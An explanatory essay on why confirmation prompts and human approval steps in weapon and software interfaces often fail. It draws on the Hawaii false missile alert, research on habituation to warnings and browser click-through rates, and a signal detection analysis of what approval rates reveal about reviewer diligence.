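# Confirmation Prompts, Warning Habituation and Rubber-Stamp Approval in Weapon Systems

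## What is a confirmation step for, and which errors can it catch?

A confirmation prompt is a message that holds an action back until a person agrees to it, like the box that appears before a computer deletes a file. Many weapon systems use one before an engagement, which is the use of a weapon against a particular target. A machine picks out a target or draws up a plan of attack, and an operator must approve it before anything happens. Conversational weapon interfaces, which let an operator direct weapons by typing or speaking ordinary language, also have this step. The step is meant to keep a human decision between the machine's output and the use of force. Critics fear that it produces rubber-stamp approval, meaning approval given without a check that could have led to refusal.

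Suppose an operator at such an interface types "engage the two launchers on the north road". The software displays a plan that assigns one drone to each vehicle and gives a time to impact, followed by the prompt "confirm engagement?" The operator types "yes". The log now contains a clear order and a clear approval, but the strike may still be an error in at least four ways.

The operator may have made a slip and typed "north" while meaning the south road. The operator or the software may have misread an order. For example, the commander wanted the launchers tracked but the operator took this as an instruction to strike them, or the software matched "the north road" to a road the operator did not mean. The operator may also be wrong about the target, and the vehicles are fuel trucks or an ally's launchers. The US Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 made this kind of error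 when they took the aircraft for missiles. Finally, the goal may be wrong. The vehicles are enemy launchers and are where the operator thinks they are, but the commander needs that road for a convoy in the evening and two burning wrecks will block it.

Research on human error distinguishes slips from other errors. MIT's course *User Interface Design & Implementation* defines a slip as a failure of execution and a mistake as an error in planning or in applying a rule. An "Are you sure?" prompt checks execution, so it is aimed at slips.

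The cognitive scientist Don Norman illustrates the difference with a computer window in *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013). Norman means to type a capital W but presses Control instead of Shift, which gives the command to close the window. A confirmation box appears. He expected a letter, so the box surprises him and he notices the slip. On another occasion he wants to close a window of temporary notes, but the active window is a different one that holds real work. The same box appears, but this time he expects it, accepts without reading, and loses the work.

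So surprise catches the slip, and the wording of the question hardly matters. This is a problem for the launchers, because every engagement order brings up a prompt. An operator who typed "north" for "south" expects the prompt and isn't surprised by it. A bare "confirm engagement?" would catch an operator who had started an attack while trying to zoom the map, but it would probably not catch an order naming the wrong road. Only the plan above the question could reveal that error, and only if the plan shows the road and the operator looks. The answer to the prompt can also be a slip. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes the "capture slip", in which a person absent-mindedly switches to a more familiar sequence of actions. One of its examples involves a confirmation box about closing a document.

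Confirmation prompts are less effective against false beliefs. Norman points out that people who have just requested an operation are usually certain that they want it, so the prompt comes at a bad moment. An operator who mistakes fuel trucks for launchers, mishears the commander or pursues the wrong goal is also sure. Watching one's own actions carefully can even add confidence in a wrong goal, because each step is correct for that goal. A "yes" is evidence that an engagement is right only to the extent that the same operator would have said "no" to a wrong one. If operators say "yes" to 99 in 100 right engagements and also to 99 in 100 wrong ones, their approval doesn't change the odds that an engagement is right.

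Early guidance did not give these prompts a much broader purpose. *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* (Smith and Mosier, 1986), a manual for the US Air Force, gives the aim as ensuring "that the user intends to do what s/he is actually doing". Its model prompt for deleting a file shows the file's name, a short description, its length and its date, so that a reasonably attentive user can tell whether it is the right file. The manual also recommends making some prompts selective. A user saving a document under the name of a different file should have to confirm, but a user saving a new version over the old one should not. One well-known system of the time required confirmation for both, and Smith and Mosier judged that confirming had become routine there and no longer protected a forgetful user.

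Both guides rely heavily on the undo command. An operator can sometimes abort a weapon in flight, but nobody can undo an impact, so a confirmation step in a weapon system has to catch errors that an office worker could undo.

### The Hawaii alert of January 2018

On 13 January 2018, phones and broadcasters across Hawaii carried a false warning that a ballistic missile was about to strike. The state's emergency management agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same channels.

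Officials first attributed the false alert to a slip. Vern Miyagi, who headed the agency, told reporters that an employee had clicked the wrong button during a drill and then clicked through a screen that read "Are you sure you want to do this?", according to Civil Beat's *False Missile Threat Mistakenly Triggered As Part Of Internal Drill* (2018).

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications and alerting systems, investigated and gave a different account, which Wiley (2018) presented in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* at a public meeting of the commission on 30 January. At 8:05 in the morning, a supervisor on the outgoing night shift telephoned the day shift, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but, contrary to the Hawaii agency's script, also included the sentence "this is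 not a drill". Three warning officers heard the call on a speakerphone. One of them said in a written statement that they heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". At 8:07 this officer selected the live missile alert from a drop-down menu that held both live and test templates. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer, who on this account believed that a missile was coming, clicked "yes".

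On that account the prompt worked as its designers intended. The officer was sure, and the answer was truthful.

The officer probably sent the alert because they believed the threat was real, but the evidence for this rests heavily on the officer's own statement, and the officer had a motive to give a good reason for the click. The officer refused to speak to the investigators, and Wiley said that the FCC therefore could not fully judge whether the alert had been sent on purpose or by accident, although the officer had correctly recalled the phrase "this is not a drill". MPR News (2018) reported the preliminary findings with more certainty, as ruling out an accidental choice from the menu. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018), published on 10 April, stated as fact that the officer "believed that the missile threat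 was real", as quoted in Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018).

The software was a poor safeguard under either explanation. Wiley told the commission that the prompt had the same wording for tests and live alerts and gave the officer no further chance to review the text. An officer who picked the live template by accident would have seen the same question that followed every test. UXmatters similarly argues that even if the alert was a mistake, the design could easily have led to slips. More than thirty years earlier, Smith and Mosier had told designers to keep real operation clearly distinct from simulated operation. A prompt that read "this will send a live missile warning to every phone in Hawaii" might well have stopped the slip that Miyagi described. It would not have stopped an officer who believed the missile was real, because that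 officer wanted to send such a warning.

The other officers on duty had heard "exercise" and knew that the call was practice, so any of them would have stopped the alert. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, a statement for the US Senate's commerce committee, reasoned that since only one employee was under the false impression, a rule requiring a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert. The agency adopted such a rule afterwards. It would have worked that morning because the second officer knew something the first did not, which would not be true of two operators looking at the same wrong label on the same screen. The FCC also addressed the source of the false belief by advising government workers not to use the phrase "this is not a drill" when they practise, according to the Associated Press's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018).

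### Consent, exception and the scale of automation

In Hawaii, the officer chose the action and the software carried it out. In the launcher exchange, the operator names a target, but the software selects which two vehicles match the description and which weapons to send. The "yes" therefore both confirms the operator's own order and approves the choices the software added. In many weapon systems the machine also proposes the target, so everything the operator approves comes from the machine.

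Engineers distinguish two ways of dividing work between a person and a machine. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace management by exception to writers on factory management such as Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted managers to receive only short summaries in which an assistant had already marked the unusual items. In the 1970s engineers assigned the assistant's task to a computer.

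Dekker and Woods also print a ten-level scale, adapted from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from full human control to full machine control.

| Level | What the machine does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves (management by consent) |
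| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts (management by exception) |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

If the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, a level 5 system holds its fire, while a level 6 system shoots. This difference is the main safety argument for requiring consent, but it matters only if operators sometimes withhold consent. If they immediately approve every request, a level 5 system will carry out the same engagements as a level 7 system, a few seconds later.

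*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, and the reason pilots cited most was control. High time pressure, heavy workload and tasks of low importance moved them towards management by exception. These are stated preferences, and they do not show which arrangement catches more errors. They also conflict when applied to weapons, because a crew defending against incoming missiles has very little time, which favours exception, but lives depend on its task, which favours consent.

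With management by exception, the difficulty is knowing when to step in. Dekker and Woods gave working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers simulated incidents from a future system in which aircraft would choose their own routes. Controllers who stepped in early had little evidence to justify it, while those who waited had to take over a situation that was already going wrong. Letting a computer flag the exceptions did not solve the problem, because it typically flagged them too early or too late. Dekker and Woods also criticize the scale for specifying who may act at each level but not how the person is supposed to decide. This applies to level 5 too, where "if the person approves" could mean watching a video feed for two minutes or pressing a key.

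### Warnings and approval requests

An operator can approve without judging for two different reasons. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, so an operator who has seen the same prompt hundreds of times stops reading it. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it, or without looking for such evidence, and it can affect an operator who reads every word of the first prompt.

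Much of the research on habituation concerns computer warnings. A warning is a request to stop, while an approval request is a request to let something proceed. Smith and Mosier wrote separate guidelines for the two, one on alerting users to conditions that threaten their data and another on requiring an extra action before a destructive command.

Someone who clicks past a warning acts against the machine's advice, whereas someone who clicks "approve" follows it. Automation bias should therefore make people heed warnings more and examine proposals less, so studies of warnings might make approval look safer than it is. The studies could also mislead in the opposite direction, because a person who meets a warning is usually in the middle of something they want to finish, and so has a motive to dismiss it that an operator reviewing a machine's proposal may lack.

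People also get rid of warnings and confirmation prompts in different ways. Norman describes workers who disconnect alarms, tape over warning lights or take out the bulbs. An operator cannot tape over a confirmation prompt, because the action waits for an answer, so the easiest way to get rid of it is to say "yes" faster. Findings about attention to a repeated message, such as how soon people stop looking at it and whether changing its appearance regains their attention, should carry over fairly well from warnings to approval requests, but the measured rates should not. For example, the share of users who click through a browser warning is not a good estimate of the share of wrong targets that an operator would approve.

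## Why do people stop reading prompts that they see often?

An operator who has answered "confirm engagement?" four hundred times may well answer the next prompt without reading it. One explanation is habituation. Typing "yes" may also have become a habit, the last movement in giving an order, which the operator completes before considering the question. Or the operator may have noticed that none of the four hundred prompts contained anything worth reading, and reasonably stopped reading them.

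Operators may approve a prompt without reading it because they have stopped noticing it or because they have concluded that it tells them nothing useful. The two cases look identical in a log, but they probably need different remedies. A new colour or layout may regain an operator's attention in the first case. It will do little in the second, because it doesn't make the prompt more informative.

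*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes habituation from habit. A habit is a learned act that a cue triggers, and people acquire it because the act has got them what they wanted. Habituation requires neither an act nor a reward. The brain involuntarily filters out a stimulus that has led to nothing in the past, so an operator can't prevent this by resolving to be careful. Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have studied, down to single-celled protozoa.

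### When the click becomes part of the command

Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, based his argument about habit in *The Humane Interface* (2000) on a claim from experimental psychology that people can pay conscious attention to only one thing at a time. He had already set out this claim in *Will Computers Ever Become Easy to Use?* (1997). It implies that someone who does two things at once must be doing one of them automatically. Raskin thought this was mostly good for designers, since a well-made interface lets users run the controls by habit and keep their attention on the work.

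Someone deleting a file is thinking about the file or what comes next, rather than the confirmation prompt. Because the prompt follows every deletion and the answer is almost always "yes", answering it becomes automatic. In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, Aza Raskin describes the result as a single gesture in which the hands close the window and click the button together. The user no longer makes a separate decision to confirm.

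Raskin rejected the idea of changing the confirming action each time so that no habit can form, a fix recorded in Brown University's course notes on the book. In a correction to the first printing, he wrote that an unpredictable action cannot stop users from confirming without thinking again about the decision, because the new action takes their attention. An operator who has to type a random four-digit code before a strike will check the code, and may never look back at the road on the map.

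There is some evidence against Raskin on this point. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), whose experiment Vance and colleagues summarise, compared ordinary security warnings with ones that put the answer buttons in a random position. Users ignored the randomised warnings less often in risky situations. This suggests that interrupting the habitual movement can bring back some thought, although some users may just have been hunting for the button. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, also considered Raskin's position too extreme. In Artima's *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005), he restated the argument about habit and said there were several arguments against it, though he agreed that everyone has met annoying confirmation boxes.

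The accident described in Salon's *Undo me!* (2000) doesn't quite fit the habit explanation, although the column presents it as an example. The columnist was taking the minutes of a board meeting on a Palm Pilot, a handheld computer, when a board member asked for a copy. He meant to choose "Beam Memo" from the menu but chose "Delete Memo". He misread the confirmation box as "Beam current memo?", clicked "OK" and lost an hour of minutes.

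So he did look at the box, and he saw the question he was expecting. In Norman's account, prompts catch slips because an unexpected box surprises the user. But a box can only surprise someone who reads enough of it to notice that it is the wrong one. An operator who expects "confirm engagement: north road" may see those words even when the screen shows the south road.

### Attention after the second exposure

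For a long time researchers inferred habituation from behaviour. Egelman and colleagues (2008), for example, found that people who ignored browser warnings about phishing (fake websites that steal passwords) tended to recognise those warnings from before. This correlation could have other causes. For example, people who spend more time online may see more warnings and also be more confident about ignoring them.

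In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues at Brigham Young University tried to observe habituation directly. They showed people security warnings repeatedly during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. KnowBe4's *Why your brain shuts down when you see a security alert* (2015) reported a large overall drop by the thirteenth exposure.

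The group also built a "polymorphic" warning, which looks different each time it appears. They tried twelve variations, and the four that held attention best were a pictorial symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) gives the fuller account. It covers one experiment with 25 people in the scanner and another with 80 more people who worked on their own computers while the researchers tracked their mouse movements as an indirect measure of attention. People habituated less to the changing warnings in both experiments.

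*Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (2014), an earlier scanner study by the same group, used pictures of ordinary software as well as warnings. Activity fell for both, though more for the warnings, so habituation evidently doesn't depend on the message being alarming. An approval request on a targeting screen looks more like ordinary software than like an alarm. Habituation to it may therefore be somewhat weaker than the studies of warnings suggest, although the request also attracts less attention to begin with.

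All of these were single sessions, and people recover from habituation when the stimulus goes away, so an operator who comes back after a night's sleep might see the prompt afresh. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, tested this by scanning the same people at the same time of day on five consecutive days. The 2018 paper repeats the results with more analysis. They recruited 16 university students and lost one to a scanner fault, leaving 15 aged 19 to 29. Each day the students saw 260 images for three seconds each. The images included 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed their appearance. Each warning appeared four times a day, and the remaining images showed ordinary software. The students rated how severe each image was while a camera followed their eyes.

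The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%. Within a day, the count fell by about a quarter of a fixation with each repeat, or about three quarters over the three repeats. Roughly half of that loss was recovered overnight, as the count rose by about 0.37 between the last showing on one day and the first showing on the next. The brain scans showed a broadly similar pattern, with most of the affected regions recovering significantly on days two to four, but none did on day five.

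The researchers predicted that the overnight recovery would keep shrinking, which would be worrying, but the evidence for this is thin. The eye-tracking statistic was weak and the brain scans didn't support the prediction. The changing warnings kept their advantage all week, but attention to them didn't recover any better overnight than attention to the fixed ones.

Fifteen students lying in a scanner are a small and unusual sample, and nobody sees 260 such images a day in ordinary life. Each image also stayed up for a fixed three seconds, so the study could not show how soon people would dismiss a prompt, as they can at a desk. Even on the fifth day, the students looked at the image for more than two of those seconds, perhaps because there was nothing else to look at.

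Looking at prompts less doesn't necessarily mean making worse decisions about them. The students kept answering sensibly as they looked less. They rated 99.8% of the images and judged the security warnings more severe than the ordinary software prompts. Each fixed warning was the same picture every time, so the students could recognise it at a glance and would have learned nothing new by looking longer. Looking less does harm only when a prompt's frame stays the same and its contents change.

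Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed online workers a dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% of people noticed immediately. In a follow-up a year later, they varied how often the box appeared, and more frequent showings cut the share who noticed to about a third. The sessions were short and the prompts unnaturally close together, but a weapon interface has the same structure, with a fixed frame and a target that changes every time.

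### Three weeks of phone permissions

The best evidence that this affects decisions outside a laboratory is the second experiment in the 2018 paper. Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Each day the students chose from ten apps in a new category. Before each installation, a box listed the permissions the app requested. Most requests were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. Some boxes contained one of four dangerous requests: to charge purchases to the user's credit card, delete photos, record from the microphone at any time, or sell web-browsing data.

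The researchers told the students not to install any app that asked for one of these four things. The students had to pass a quiz on the list before they started, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. The researchers also pretended to have no connection with the app store, so that the danger would seem real. Of 134 students, 102 stayed long enough for their data to count. They saw an average of 4.74 boxes per weekday, or about 71 each over the three weeks, and about 26 of those contained a dangerous request.

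About half of the students saw a box that always looked the same. The rest saw one that changed each time among 16 designs, half of them animated. The researchers introduced a new set of four designs every four days to keep them novel.

| Refused the dangerous apps | At the start | After three weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed box (55 students) | 87% | 55% |
| Varying box (47 students) | 87% | 76% |

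With the fixed box, the share of dangerous apps that the students installed rose from about one in eight to nearly half. They still remembered the rule and cared about it. In a questionnaire at the end, they rated the dangerous permissions 6.03 out of 7 for concern, against 1.97 for the harmless ones. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next dangerous app, although this estimate is imprecise.

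This task is closer to an approval step than those in most research on warnings. About two thirds of the boxes were fine, so the right answer was usually "yes", and students had to spot the bad ones. The percentages above are therefore detection rates, meaning the share of wrong proposals that a person refuses. The paper doesn't report how often students refused harmless apps, so a few of the early refusals could have come from general caution.

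The experiment can't separate habituation from what the researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so some may have learned that the warning didn't signal real danger. The researchers reply that students who saw the varying box had the same experience and refused far more often. This is a good but partial answer, which implies that the box's appearance accounted for around 21 points of the 32-point drop in refusals with the fixed box. The remaining 11 points, which were lost even with the varying box, could be due to habituation to the variations, a learned judgment that the apps were harmless, or boredom with a task that paid up to 40 dollars.

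The study also lasted only three weeks. The varying box was still becoming less effective at the end, and nobody knows how the two groups would have compared after six months. A test of variation as a remedy for weapon interfaces would need to last about that long.

### When ignoring the prompt is reasonable

Cormac Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who click past warnings, whom researchers often described as careless, were mostly right to do so. He found that the time and effort users spend following security advice usually outweigh the protection it gives them from some rare harm.

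He imagines an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Averaged over all users, that is a tenth of an hour per user per year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Any advice that takes users longer than that each day to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly, and reading a single warning properly takes more than a second.

Herley's strongest example was the certificate warning, which a browser displays when it can't verify a website's identity. A warning could mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but Herley wrote that, as far as he could determine, every certificate error that users saw was a false alarm. Adrienne Porter Felt of Google's Chrome security team later listed the harmless causes in a talk, *Improving SSL warnings*. They include a computer whose clock is wrong, a Wi-Fi network that requires the user to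 log in, antivirus software, and filters at a school or an employer. Someone who has seen twenty of these warnings without coming to harm is right to expect that the next one is probably a false alarm too.

This differs from habituation because the user has read the message, at least in the past, and has drawn a conclusion from it. Making the message more noticeable will not change that conclusion, and might annoy the user into reaching it sooner. Only a higher ratio of real alarms to false ones would help.

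Herley's arithmetic gives a very different result for weapons. Suppose that a careful look at an engagement prompt takes ten seconds and that one prompt in a thousand contains an error the operator would catch by looking. Operators would then spend 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, for each error caught. That might be too long to spend avoiding a nuisance on a home computer, but it is very little time to spend preventing a strike on an allied vehicle. The exception is when the crew can't spare ten seconds, as with an incoming missile.

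The operator's experience doesn't reflect these stakes. At fifty prompts a day, this operator would find an error about once in twenty working days, and all the other careful checks would find nothing. Day to day, the prompts would feel much like certificate warnings. Even an operator who knows that checking is worthwhile can learn from hundreds of uneventful prompts to expect it to find nothing.

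A bare confirmation prompt is even worse, because it gives the reader no information. According to tianpan.co's *The Are-You-Sure Confirmation Step Your Users Learned to Click Through* (2026), an opinion piece about AI agents that act on a user's behalf, the answer is always "yes". People can stop reading such a question without being lazy or tired.

### Why most people heed some warnings

Laboratory studies from around 2010 made it look plausible that repetition leads nearly everyone to click through all warnings. Krol and colleagues (2012) saw 81% of their participants ignore a download warning, and 56% of those people later blamed seeing warnings every day. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that participants remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk or the setting had changed.

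In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied how people responded to browser warnings on their own computers. They used the reporting systems in Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome to observe more than 25 million warnings, and calculated the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that users dismiss to continue to the site.

| Warning | Click-through rate |
| --- | --- |
| Firefox, malware and phishing | about a tenth |
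| Chrome, malware and phishing | about a quarter |
| Firefox, certificate errors | about a third |
| Chrome, certificate errors | 70.2% |

So people heeded most warnings in three of the four groups. Akhawe and Felt concluded that security experts should not give up on communicating with ordinary users. They thought the 70.2% meant that either people were ignoring valid warnings or Chrome was tiring them out with invalid ones.

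Herley's argument explains part of the pattern. People in both browsers dismissed certificate warnings, which are usually false alarms, more often than malware warnings. Akhawe and Felt also found that people obeyed warnings about the most common certificate error least often and responded to them fastest, and took this as a sign of warning fatigue. Either habituation or learned judgment could explain this result, since both would make people faster and more dismissive.

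Chrome's users dismissed certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox's did, and false alarms don't explain the difference. The two groups of users may differ, but the design of the warnings was clearly part of the cause. Google later tested a certificate warning that used visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice, and adherence rose by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released the new warning with Chrome 37, adherence in ordinary use rose from 37% to 62%. Most of those people had presumably seen many certificate warnings before, so whatever fatigue they had was not permanent.

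The lecture slides *Usable Security Warnings*, which review field results of this kind, conclude that neither the number of clicks needed to get past a warning nor hiding the button to proceed has a large effect. If that carries over to confirmation prompts, a second "are you sure?" after the first would add very little, because it would become the next step in Raskin's gesture.

Users' existing beliefs also affect whether they heed a warning. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that users clicked through Chrome's malware warning about a fifth of the time. They consistently heeded it for websites they had not visited before, but were much less predictable about sites they knew. This is sensible when a familiar site has always been safe, but it also lets an attacker reach users by infecting a site they trust. The Hawaii officer similarly had a strong belief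 and a message that contained no reason to doubt it.

### Stakes, training and requests for approval

The stakes in these studies were much lower than in a decision to kill someone. Browser users risked an infected computer or a stolen account at worst, and the students with the app store risked some course credit. Higher stakes might keep people reading for longer. They would presumably make an operator more willing to stop and look again, but it is much less clear that they would slow habituation, which is involuntary. None of these experiments tested this by varying the stakes.

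The participants also had no training in the task beyond a short quiz. Raskin's chapter on habit, *Cognetics and the Locus of Attention*, opens with the claim that many features of human performance don't depend on expertise. The browser data offer weak support for this. According to the lecture slides, technical users, such as those who ran Linux, clicked through warnings more often than others, though the slides leave open whether this was curiosity or confidence. But Linux users haven't practised examining warnings, whereas a weapons crew may have drilled a checking procedure until the checks became habitual, in which case Raskin's mechanism would help them. Doctors who dismiss hospital alerts are a closer comparison, since they are trained and responsible for lives.

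Google could steer people towards the safe choice because it knew which choice that was, as the designers of almost any security warning do. An interface that asks an operator to approve a target can't do this, because software that could identify its wrong proposals would not make them. The redesign that worked best for browser warnings therefore has no straightforward equivalent for approval requests. A designer could make refusal the easier answer every time, but operators would then turn down some correct engagements.

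The app-store students also had an easier job than a weapon operator. The box stated in plain words the evidence that an app was dangerous, and the students had a list of the four things to look for, so they only had to pay attention. After three weeks, those with the fixed box still missed nearly half of the dangerous apps. An operator may read every word of a plan to strike two vehicles and find nothing wrong, because the plan labels a fuel truck a "launcher".

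## Does a high approval rate show that nobody is checking?

The log records the same "yes" whether an operator studies a plan for two minutes or never looks at it. An outsider can calculate the approval rate, the share of all recommendations that a person approves. A rate of 95% could come from rubber-stamping, but a good reviewer of a good machine would approve about the same share.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer refuses 50, of which 24 are wrong and 26 are right. A careless reviewer also refuses 50, but picks them at random.

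| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer (on average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations refused | 24 | 1.5 |
| Right recommendations refused | 26 | 48.5 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 6 | 28.5 |

About 0.6% of the engagements approved after the careful review are wrong, compared with 3% after the careless review, the same as with no review. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of engagements, a higher rate than in either review.

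Counting correct decisions does little to show whether anyone is checking, because the careful reviewer decides 968 of 1,000 cases correctly and someone who approves everything without looking gets 970 right.

The approval rate becomes informative if the error rate is also known, because reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of recommendations they refuse. If 30 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer approves 99%, the ten refusals can include at most a third of the errors. A reviewer who approves 99.9% can have caught at most one. But if only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks perfectly would also approve 99.9%.

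### Sensitivity and threshold

The approval rate mixes together how well a person can tell wrong recommendations from right ones and how much evidence they want before rejecting one. Signal detection theory separates the two, treating a wrong recommendation as the "signal". *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models that do the overseeing.

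Signal detection theory assumes that each recommendation gives the reviewer some evidence that it is wrong. Wrong recommendations give more evidence on average, but the amounts for right and wrong recommendations overlap. A real launcher under a tarpaulin can look odd, and a fuel truck seen from above can look just like a launcher. In the simplest version, the evidence for each kind follows a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The reviewer refuses any recommendation whose evidence is above some threshold.

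To calculate sensitivity, one converts the detection rate and the false-refusal rate (the share of correct recommendations refused) into positions on a standard bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. The careful reviewer refuses 80% of wrong recommendations, a position of 0.84, and 2.7% of correct ones, a position of −1.93, so sensitivity is about 2.8. The careless reviewer refuses 5% of both, so the two positions are equal and sensitivity is 0.

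Even a diligent operator would have a sensitivity of 0 if they saw only the label "launcher", so a score of 0 doesn't prove laziness. To score higher, a reviewer needs information that the machine lacked or used badly.

The threshold is a separate matter. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best one, which in the terms used here is:

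best threshold = (right recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations) × (cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a missed error)

A threshold of 32 means that the reviewer should refuse only if they see something at least 32 times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. This is the best threshold in the example if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, since 970 divided by 30 is about 32.

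Suppose the operator notices that a "launcher" has the proportions of a fuel truck, a mismatch that is ten times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 32 to 1, the chance that this one is wrong is still only about 24%. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, the chance would be about 1%. A reviewer who approved in that case would have noticed the discrepancy and judged the odds correctly.

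Whether approving is the right decision then depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Most people would hold fire on a vehicle with a 24% chance of being a fuel truck, because they think destroying the wrong vehicle is much worse than letting a launcher go for the moment. The table shows what a reviewer with the same sensitivity as the careful reviewer would achieve by always using the best threshold.

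| A missed error costs | Errors caught, if 30 in 1,000 are wrong | Right ones refused, per 1,000 | Errors caught, if 1 in 1,000 is wrong | Right ones refused, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the same as a false refusal | 55% | 4 | 13% | fewer than 1 |
| 7 times as much | 80% | 26 | 34% | fewer than 1 |
| 100 times as much | 96% | about 160 | 71% | 13 |

The careful reviewer in the example acts as if a missed error were about seven times as bad as a false refusal. If the machine improves until only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who is just as good at spotting errors and weighs the two mistakes the same way should let about two thirds of the errors through. Total harm still falls because there are far fewer errors. But the reviewer contributes less and less to that reduction, and their approval rate climbs towards 100% even though they are just as diligent.

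If a missile-defence crew wrongly refuses to fire, a real missile may land on its own side. Wrongly refusing could therefore be about as harmful as wrongly approving, in which case a rational crew would approve nearly everything.

The formula treats the evidence as fixed, but a reviewer with time can raise their sensitivity by asking for another camera angle. It also assumes that the reviewer knows how often the machine errs. Douer and Meyer found in experiments that people who were poor at a classification task relied too little on a machine that was much better at it, so a reviewer can also be too ready to refuse.

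Douer and Meyer's own measure of human responsibility shows how hard it is to find a substitute for counting errors. It is the share of the uncertainty about a person's choices that remains once the machine's output is known. It equals 0 if the output settles what the person does and 1 if the person's choices are independent of it. In the example, the machine's output is "engage" all 1,000 times, so it doesn't help predict either reviewer's refusals, and both reviewers score 1. The measure describes who influenced the outcome, so it counts random refusals too.

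### Rare targets in visual search

People shift their threshold when what they are looking for is rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual search, in which a person looks for a target among other objects. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

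Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated this with 20 young adults who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The ten who worked under the usual conditions missed 10% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. The rate at which they reported tools that weren't there also fell, from 0.7% to 0.06%. Using the calculation above, these averages give a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three levels of rarity. So their ability to tell the images apart seems not to have changed, although their miss rate tripled.

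The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They ended up missing 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences between the levels were no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed "no" out of habit. The participants took less than three seconds per image on average, so this finding probably matters most for quick approvals. A few seconds to take back a "yes" would help an operator who noticed the fuel truck a moment too late, but not one who never noticed it.

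*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough summary, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had a very large effect on the threshold (a standardised difference of 1.80) and no reliable effect on sensitivity (0.13). The true effect on the threshold may be smaller, since small studies tended to report bigger effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. In most of the studies, targets were present in 2% to 5% of cases, close to the 3% in the example.

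The main new finding was that the shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, presumably because they learned from hundreds of confirmations that nothing was there to expect nothing. In some classification tasks without feedback, people have shifted the other way, counting more borderline cases as targets. Operators often don't find out whether a vehicle they approved was really a launcher, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much rarity would affect them. But a system that reports only successes to operators could have the same effect as constant feedback.

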